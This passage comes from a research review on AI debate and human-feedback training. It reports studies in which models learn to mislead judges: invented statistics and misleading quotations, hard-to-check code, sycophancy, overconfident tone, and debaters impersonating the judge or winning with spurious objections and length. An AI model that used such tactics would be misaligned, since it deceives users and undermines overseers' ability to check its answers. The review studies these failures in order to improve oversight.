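After giving a verdict, participants said whether either side had argued in a biased way. Some bias was reported by 55% of those who read manipulated debates and 49% of those who read plain ones. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation.

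People who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have made them discount the argument. But they were asked to identify the manipulated side after giving their verdict, and people may be more willing to call an argument biased once they have rejected it. Someone who chose the other side for unrelated reasons could then answer correctly without having noticed the style beforehand.

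Judges who identified the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). The manipulated side was right half the time, so discounting it for its style alone would not be expected to help. Neither experience judging debates nor familiarity with the particular manipulation reliably protected judges.

Judges who reported high confidence were right less than half the time. Confidence had predicted accuracy better in Carro and colleagues' experiments on scientific subjects, so an organisation would have to test whether confident verdicts are reliable for its own kind of question.

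Relying on physical evidence looked more promising. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this difference came from *The Diamond Necklace*, in which the thief's pointed heels marked the bedroom carpet and the innocent suspect was a colonel with large pockets. In that story, 85% of those who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, those who relied on it did slightly worse than the others. Across the manipulated debates, participants who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

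Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments. Checklists have made some courtroom decisions more consistent, but nobody in this experiment used one. The necklace story suggests that a checklist would help most if it led judges to a decisive clue. Someone would have to know in advance how to describe that clue.

### Speaking order

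Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could be partly or wholly due to the stories rather than the speaking order. The stories differed greatly in difficulty. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% for the story about the missing quarterback to 29% for the one about a missing briefcase.

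In the plain debates, people chose the first speaker 71% of the time, while the six models used for screening chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts on the same texts. So the first speakers' cases were not stronger for every reader, although models and people may also have weighed the clues differently.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, also found that a model judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of debaters when they spoke in turn. In that format, the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument before replying and has the last word. Liu and colleagues' second speakers had less of an advantage, because each rebuttal answered a planned accusation instead of the opponent's actual words.

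The size of the effect varies too. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested groups of models that debated and then answered questions themselves. Speaking order mattered more than anonymity or the randomness of the models' wording, but its effect was small on five of the datasets.

Speaking order is easier to deal with than style because a developer can assign it at random. Over many debates, neither debater then gains an advantage from it, and although it adds noise to the training signal, it doesn't reward any particular behaviour. Where the debaters write simultaneously, the developer can also show the debate in one order to some judges and in the reverse order to others. Randomisation can't correct for jargon in the same way, because each debater controls its own style.

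### Expressed confidence between debaters

Liu and colleagues did not manipulate expressed confidence, and they instructed the models not to let style change how certain a claim was. The experiment therefore does not show how the confidence heuristic works when a human judge hears two advisers who disagree.

Some experiments with models involve confidence, but the debaters are usually trying to reach a correct answer together. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), each model sees the others' confidence scores and is told that they reflect reliability, which amounts to an instruction to use the confidence heuristic. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains models to give calibrated scores from 0 to 10 and to take one another's scores into account. Their shared goal gives these models a reason to admit doubt that a debater rewarded for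 beating its opponent doesn't have.

Even when debating models share a goal, their confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the models' confidence in the second round correlated strongly with their confidence in the first (0.69) but barely with accuracy (0.10). Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, while those given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time.

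Debate can still correct confident mistakes. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect, with instructions to be confident. In 577 cases, the first model began with a wrong answer and more than 90% confidence, and the other model persuaded it to correct the mistake. But these models could change their answers when they heard a better argument, whereas debaters with assigned answers have to keep defending them and a judge has to decide who is right.

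If both debaters always sound certain, neither gains an advantage, but the judge loses a useful cue. A debater who honestly says "probably" could lose to one who says "certainly", as plain arguments sometimes lost to manipulated ones. Researchers could easily test this with human judges by changing only the expressed confidence in Liu and colleagues' debates and letting the opponent challenge it.

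### Arguing for what the debater believes

If debaters argue more persuasively for what they believe, there is more reason to hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether they do, using 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently, including when they reworded the question. Four models then debated one another, with a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four won more often when defending their own beliefs.

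But another model, GPT-5-chat, preferred arguments that went against the debater's own beliefs. When it compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated these clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. The researchers suggest that defending a position one rejects may take more elaborate argument, as lying sometimes does for people, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI.

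A simpler explanation is that the debaters and the judge already agreed. Models trained on similar material may have similar opinions, so a debater arguing for its own belief would often be arguing for the judge's. In debates where the models wrote simultaneously, the judge gave the same answer to a question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were debating and whichever side each defended. The experiment gives little support to the idea that sincerity itself is persuasive. It also cannot show whether debate leads people to the truth, because the questions had no correct answers and no humans judged the debates.

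However, the quality ratings suggest that checklists could mislead judges. If a judge scored each side for clarity and use of evidence, a debater might score highest when arguing for the answer it did not believe.

When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often switched to defending the side the judge would prefer. In a real debate, a model could also use information about the judge to choose its arguments.

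### Steering towards a judge's mistakes

Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer towards the judge's cognitive blind spots, areas where people already make mistakes. A debater that can do this does not need an unusually persuasive style.

A judge's high accuracy on ordinary questions is little protection against being misled, because debaters influence which questions the judge sees. An honest debater can steer away from points the judge misunderstands, but may be unable to if the whole case rests on one. Irving and colleagues warned in the original debate proposal that an argument may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the human does not.

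UK AISI proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human's answer on a small share of questions. To stop the attacker from deciding case by case, the developer would save a copy of it before the debate and ask the copy which answers it would overrule. The developer could then test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it stayed within that limit.

A reader's objection to the post shows how this could also defeat true claims. Suppose the limit is 1% of a million questions, or 10,000. Whether the patient's surgeon gave a proper warning might depend on only 20 of them. The attacker could overrule all 20 answers and stay far below the limit, so even a well-supported claim would lose.

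Another reader asked how to measure the human error rate without knowing the right answers. One suggested method is to give a sample of the questions to teams with more time and expertise. Another option is to raise the limit until the system stops doing useful work and then lower it slightly, but this would set the limit by what keeps the system useful instead of by what is safe.

### Juries and shared errors

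Irving and colleagues also suggested that a majority vote of several judges might be better than one judge's verdict. Voudouris develops this into debate by jury, but warns that it works only if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and that voting can amplify a bias they share.

By the formula in the previous section, the majority vote of three jurors who are each right 60% of the time is right 64.8% of the time, but only if their errors are independent. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single juror.

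A jury can be less accurate than a single judge when its members share a blind spot. Suppose a debater finds a kind of question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time. Even if the jurors' errors are independent, the majority of a three-person jury will be right only 35.2% of the time. Adding jurors makes this worse. With 101 jurors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time if each juror were 60% accurate, but only about 2% of the time if each were 40% accurate.

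A majority vote can amplify the effect of a style that sways most jurors. Suppose each juror is right 55% of the time in a plain debate, and the dishonest side then adopts a style that lowers each juror's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, to 46.4%. The accuracy of a three-person majority falls by 12.9 points, from 57.5% to 44.6%.

Juries therefore need people who are susceptible to different styles, which is harder than recruiting people with different backgrounds. Liu and colleagues recruited from 35 countries, and the manipulations still shifted the overall result. They also found no clear sign that people with any of the kinds of experience they measured were unaffected by the styles. A debater might also combine several styles and sway jurors who would each have resisted one of them.

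Disagreement among jurors can be a sign that a question is hard, but unanimous jurors can still be wrong. In the missing briefcase story, 29% of the participants who explained their verdicts chose the culprit. Three independent jurors with that accuracy would agree on the wrong suspect 36% of the time and on the right one 2% of the time, so an organisation that trusted unanimous juries would accept about fifteen wrong verdicts for every right one.

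## Training on human approval

When developers train a model on human ratings, no opponent challenges its answers. The model can learn to produce anything that makes raters prefer an answer, including a certain tone or length.

### From a rater's preference to a model's habit

Suppose raters compare an assertive and a plain version of the same answer and choose the assertive one 60% of the time. Developers usually fit the reward model so that the difference between two scores matches how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

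chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If raters prefer the assertive version 60% of the time, the reward model has to score it about 0.41 higher to match. If raters favor long answers or answers that agree with the user, those answers also get higher scores.

Developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes for high scores. In the example, the odds of an assertive answer grow by a factor of 1.5^β, so a mild preference among raters can lead the model to choose the assertive version almost every time. A model that originally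 used each version half the time would use the assertive one 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

Raters reward correctness too, but a model may find it harder to supply. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one 70% of the time, which is a stronger preference than the one for assertiveness. If the original model gets a hard question right once in a thousand attempts, training at β = 5 raises this only to 6.5%. The formula reweights answers that the model already gives, and a model can usually change its tone more easily than it can find a right answer. (Real training can do better than this, because a model can apply what it learns from one question to others.)

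Shapira and colleagues use the same reasoning to work out when training increases sycophancy. If the original model almost always corrects a false belief, there is little agreement for training to amplify. If it sometimes agrees, light training increases agreement whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Heavier training can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing answers have very high scores. In the experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and the model's behaviour shifted in every configuration.

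### Assertiveness and missed errors

Raters seem to overlook errors in assertive answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and asked other workers to rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more work to find.

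The researchers then told models to write either assertively or cautiously, without showing crowdworkers these instructions. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

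Assertiveness also correlated strongly with rated quality (0.68), but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The evidence about training was weaker still. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings, but the models differed in many other ways. There is better evidence that assertive wording makes errors harder for raters to notice, as the presentation premise predicts.

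### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They often apologised and changed a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

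To find out whether raters encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. Agreement was one of the best predictors of which answer raters had preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

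In another experiment, which used 266 common misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also favoured explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A good justification can therefore help win approval for true answers as well as false ones.

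Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. Choosing the draft that the reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, reduced two of the three forms that Sharma and colleagues measured. The reward model was still a poor filter when the drafts came from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers it picked from 4,096 drafts were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred the truth.

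More recent work suggests that raters prefer agreement less strongly than these results might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices. The first was Anthropic's, and the second came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The third was Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user.

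| Preference data | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People often preferred agreement most strongly when it was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap between the "more" and "less" columns was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

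But a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. If a reward model learned these as general preferences, the formula above would turn an even split into about 86% agreeable answers at β = 5 with the first two datasets, and 62% with the third. Training would do less harm if the reward model could distinguish true claims from false ones and learned to reward agreement when the user is right, rather than agreement in general.

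*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI account that attributes this kind of regression to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training.

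The problem did not end with that update. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven families of models in 2025 and found that a user's simple statement of opinion led the models to agree with false beliefs 64% of the time on average. Training on ratings is not the only cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

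### Rewards for sounding sure

Reward models also rate answers higher when they express more confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after training on preferences. After training, the models gave mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions used a wider range. The paper then tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, adding a random high confidence score to one copy and a random low one to the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad.

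This bias probably did not come from raters' reactions to confidence scores, because the usual preference data contain few such scores. The reward models may have learned a general preference for assured language and applied it to numbers, but the experiment does not establish this.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence, scores the rest of the answer as *q*, and then calculates

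reward = *q* + 2 × (*q* − average score) × (*s* − 0.5),

where *s* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For an answer one point below average, the adjustments are reversed. The model therefore earns more by being confident only when its answer is good by the reward model's standards.

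Both methods improved calibration in tests on six datasets with little or no loss of accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the first reduced the average gap between one model's stated confidence and its accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. But both methods rely on the preferences of raters or of the reward model to define a good answer. If raters miss an error because the argument is persuasive, either method will teach the model to be confident about that error. The second method removes only the stated confidence, so an assured tone elsewhere in the answer can still raise its score.

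*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested still preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A correction reduced the bias in every model, and it raised the preference for hedged answers by an amount that depended on the model's actual uncertainty.

Even if developers removed the bias from a reward model, human approval could still favour unhedged answers, as it did in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. Developers who want to encourage honest hedging have to make the reward depend on whether the answer was right.

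Reward models can also exaggerate people's tastes or depart from them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people when one answer contained more of a feature such as jargon. The two diverged by more than 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for structured formatting. A model that learns to write vague, jargon-filled answers may therefore be exploiting the reward model's preferences more than those of its human raters. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model's scores also correlated moderately (0.34) with answer length.

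### Correcting votes for style

Public rankings of models have a similar problem, because a model can win votes with longer or better-formatted answers. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction for answer length, headings, bold text and lists. The method adds these features to the formula that predicts which answer people will choose. A model's rating then estimates how often it would win if its opponent's answers had the same length and formatting.

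The correction changed the ranking considerably. Arena, as the site is now called, reported that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also corrected for emoji and emotional tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for length was 0.24, compared with 0.03 for headings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking from September 2025 that corrects for length, formatting and how long answers take to load.

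These corrections show that style is correlated with votes, but not how much style causes them. A long answer may win because it contains more useful information, in which case correcting for length removes some of the model's real advantage. The corrections also account only for measured features, and none of those listed would detect an invented statistic or an assured tone.

Developers can also overfit to votes without training on them directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on Chatbot Arena and disclosed only selected scores. Testing several versions and releasing the one that wins the most votes selects for approval, much as training does. Correcting the ranking for length would reduce the reward for long answers only if developers aimed for the corrected score.

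### Wen and colleagues' experiment

The studies above mostly examine raters, reward models or trained models separately. Wen and colleagues studied the whole process and measured correctness separately from human approval. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. Llama 2 chose between two answers to questions about long passages and gave an argument for its choice. Deepseek-Coder wrote programs to solve competition-style problems.

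The researchers trained the question-answering model using one of two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The correlation between the rule's results and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

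The researchers then had people judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

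| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column shows the false positive rate, which the researchers calculated only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, judges did worse than chance after training.

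Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result was not due to a few gullible judges. The judges also did not seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written by the trained model.

### What the models learned

The question-answering model learned to justify wrong answers better. It already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsense or irrelevant. After training, its invented evidence sounded more authoritative and included made-up statistics. The model also chose misleading extracts from the passage and made fewer obvious logical errors. Its arguments became more consistent, whereas before training it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

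After training, the programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. Judges had to rely more on testing, and the programs often passed every test the judges wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests but all of the judge's tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its clear structure helped the judge find the mistake.

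These habits have more to do with justification than with expressed confidence. Wen and colleagues did not test whether the models used more assured wording, so the experiment does not show that training exploited the confidence heuristic. But it does show that training can weaken the checks meant to protect judges. A reader can normally check a quotation against the passage, but may not notice on a quick look that a well-chosen quotation is misleading.

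Developers may also have trouble detecting this from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a method for spotting flawed programs on the programs from their own experiment, and it did little better than chance. The same method had been almost perfect on programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed ones.

### Training on correct answers instead

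To test whether any further training would have made the models more persuasive, for example by making their writing more fluent, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. The question-answering model was rewarded only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. People then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

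Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the original rewards. Since the starting models and training method were the same, the difference supports the claim that the flawed rewards made the models more misleading. The results also show that the method could improve correctness when the reward favoured it.

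The comparison is harder to interpret for question answering. The new reward did not depend on the model's argument, so training gave the model no incentive to make it convincing, and judges often said they were unsure. Rewarding clear arguments only when they were also sound might have raised approval more. In programming, both rewards applied to the whole program, so the comparison better isolates the effect of using a reward that accounts for errors the old one missed.

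### Objections and a failed replication

The experiment has limits. Larger models might learn more right answers from the same training, or become more persuasive when wrong. Judges had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which many people would need a quarter of an hour to read, and they might have caught more errors with more time. The programming reward also directly imitated hasty checking. The model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, so it unsurprisingly learned to pass other simple tests. Judges' own tests could still have exposed the errors, but often did not.

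Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward models were not given the passages, so they could not check whether an argument was true to its source. The language model was given only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, this was too little to answer the question in 86% to 89% of cases. Under these conditions, training could make the model more convincing but not more accurate.

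Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model. The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passages to both the reward model and the language model, switched the language model to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy barely rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased.

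Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real raters also have too little time and information. Their reply has some merit, since a rater who cannot read a long document is in much the same position as the reward model. But the paper had presented its training as standard practice without mentioning the missing passages, and a developer would normally let the language model read the document it is asked about.

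The replication covered one of the three set-ups and did not include human judges, so the original false positive rates still stand as measurements of how those trained models affected people. But it undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training made the model more accurate, which fits the argument that the risk depends on how well the judge can check answers.

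In the replication, the better-trained model still gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and nobody measured whether people had become more likely to accept them. Training can make a model both more accurate and more misleading if it improves the model's answers and also its arguments for wrong answers.

The programming result has held up somewhat better. Chandna and colleagues found that the training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, and they suggest that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the model trained on the full set of tests presumably worked under the same limits, and it misled judges much less. The limits may have increased the effect, but they do not easily explain why it depended so much on the reward.

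## Training and testing debaters with a model as judge

Researchers studying what debaters learn when rewarded for winning mostly use a language model as the judge, because training requires far more verdicts than people could give. Kenton and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on every debate. In a post about that experiment, they add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for a person to judge quickly.

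These experiments are relevant to human judges because, with either kind of judge, a debater gets the same reward for winning by exploiting the judge's errors as for winning by being right. They may also matter in their own right, because Kenton and colleagues expect current AI systems to supply the rewards for training the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. But models and people make different errors, so a trick that fools one may not fool the other. In the plain detective-story debates described earlier, most people chose the first speaker, while models more often chose the second.

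### Solutions that a small model can check

An earlier kind of training provides some evidence that a model can stand in for people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model then earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful role and with incorrect ones when it played a sneaky role. The next round's verifier trained on solutions from both roles.

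People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The clarity and the subtle errors that developed against a small model seem to affect people too. The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Another flawed pilot tested a model rewarded only for convincing the verifier and found no significant change in people's accuracy.

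Training for clear solutions lowered accuracy. The model trained this way got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct, whose solutions became hard for people to follow. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check, keeping the same answer. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a single model trained to do both jobs was right 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

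Both methods need known answers during training, and neither gives the judge an opponent's reply to read. They provide some evidence on whether lessons learned from a model judge apply to people, but little on the opposition premise.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not see. They first trained the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier experiments to make it judge more like a person. Before that, it had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to win brought no such gain. This is some evidence against the opposition premise, but the debaters could quote the hidden story, so they may have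 improved by choosing better evidence.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues, writing in August 2026, removed the hidden text. Their debates are about mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Each debate has four steps:

1. The generator reasons privately about a problem and writes a solution.
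2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the generator and the critic, and training updated it in both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what was happening.

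They tracked the judge's discrimination with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. With *TP* and *FP* for the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* for the wrong and right answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

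This coefficient picks up changes that overall accuracy can miss. In the invented example near the start, assured wording cut the coefficient from 0.33 to 0.16 but barely changed the share of correct verdicts (80% to 79%).

When the generator trained without a critic, its reward kept rising. Its accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge's discrimination declined steadily. The generator learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

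With a critic, the judge's discrimination stayed stable for much longer, and the generator did not develop the same tricks, though it still took unjustified shortcuts. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

### Why lasting accuracy matters more than the peak

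The two-point gain is small, and the researchers' 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is too high, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. More importantly, accuracy with a critic levelled off instead of falling.

Without a critic, a developer can reach the 72.6% peak only by stopping training at the right moment, and needs the correct answers to know when that is. On a task without known answers, the developer would see only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. Stopping late does much less harm when training includes a critic.

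Some of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through, and after that neither the generator nor the critic improved consistently against the other's earlier versions. If debate had only delayed the damage, accuracy might have fallen later in the run.

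Two other remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, much as human raters often do for RLHF, but the generator learned to exploit this judge even faster. In the other, the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered peak accuracy and did not prevent the later decline.

Kenton and colleagues also found a reason why training might favour persuasion over correctness. When the judge supplied the reward, the generator earned nearly as much on new problems as on the ones it had trained on. The drop on new problems was much larger when the reward came from the correct answers. They suggest that exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. A firm tone could carry over to new problems in the same way, since a model can use it on any subject.

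### The critic that won by writing more

Debate did not work at first, because the judge favoured length. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Liu and colleagues' human judges also tended to favour longer arguments, though the longer arguments in that study contained an extra reason.

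The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that a debater trained with current models will exploit its judge unless developers restrict it. The drawback of a limit is that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

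Even with the limit, the critic relied partly on style. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to insist that a solution contained an "irrefutable flaw". It was instructed to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but later it rarely conceded, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

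This worries Kenton and colleagues less than it might, because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, it doesn't matter if the critic lies, as long as the generator learns to be correct.

Some arithmetic shows when that can work. Let *a* again be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the false positive rate. The generator raises its chance of acceptance by *a* − *f* when it gets an answer right instead of wrong. The figures below are invented.

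| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Often wins with empty objections | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Almost always wins | 3% | 1% | 2 points |

In the second row, the judge rejects half of the right answers, but the generator's incentive to be right is unchanged. In the last row, almost nothing the generator writes affects the verdict, as seems to have happened before the word limit. A critic's empty objections are therefore tolerable in training as long as they hurt right and wrong answers about equally and leave the generator some chance of winning. They would be much more harmful if a person had to act on the verdict, as the patient with the malpractice claim does.

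### More accurate answers and worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues (2026) found the same mixture in a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. They also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training.

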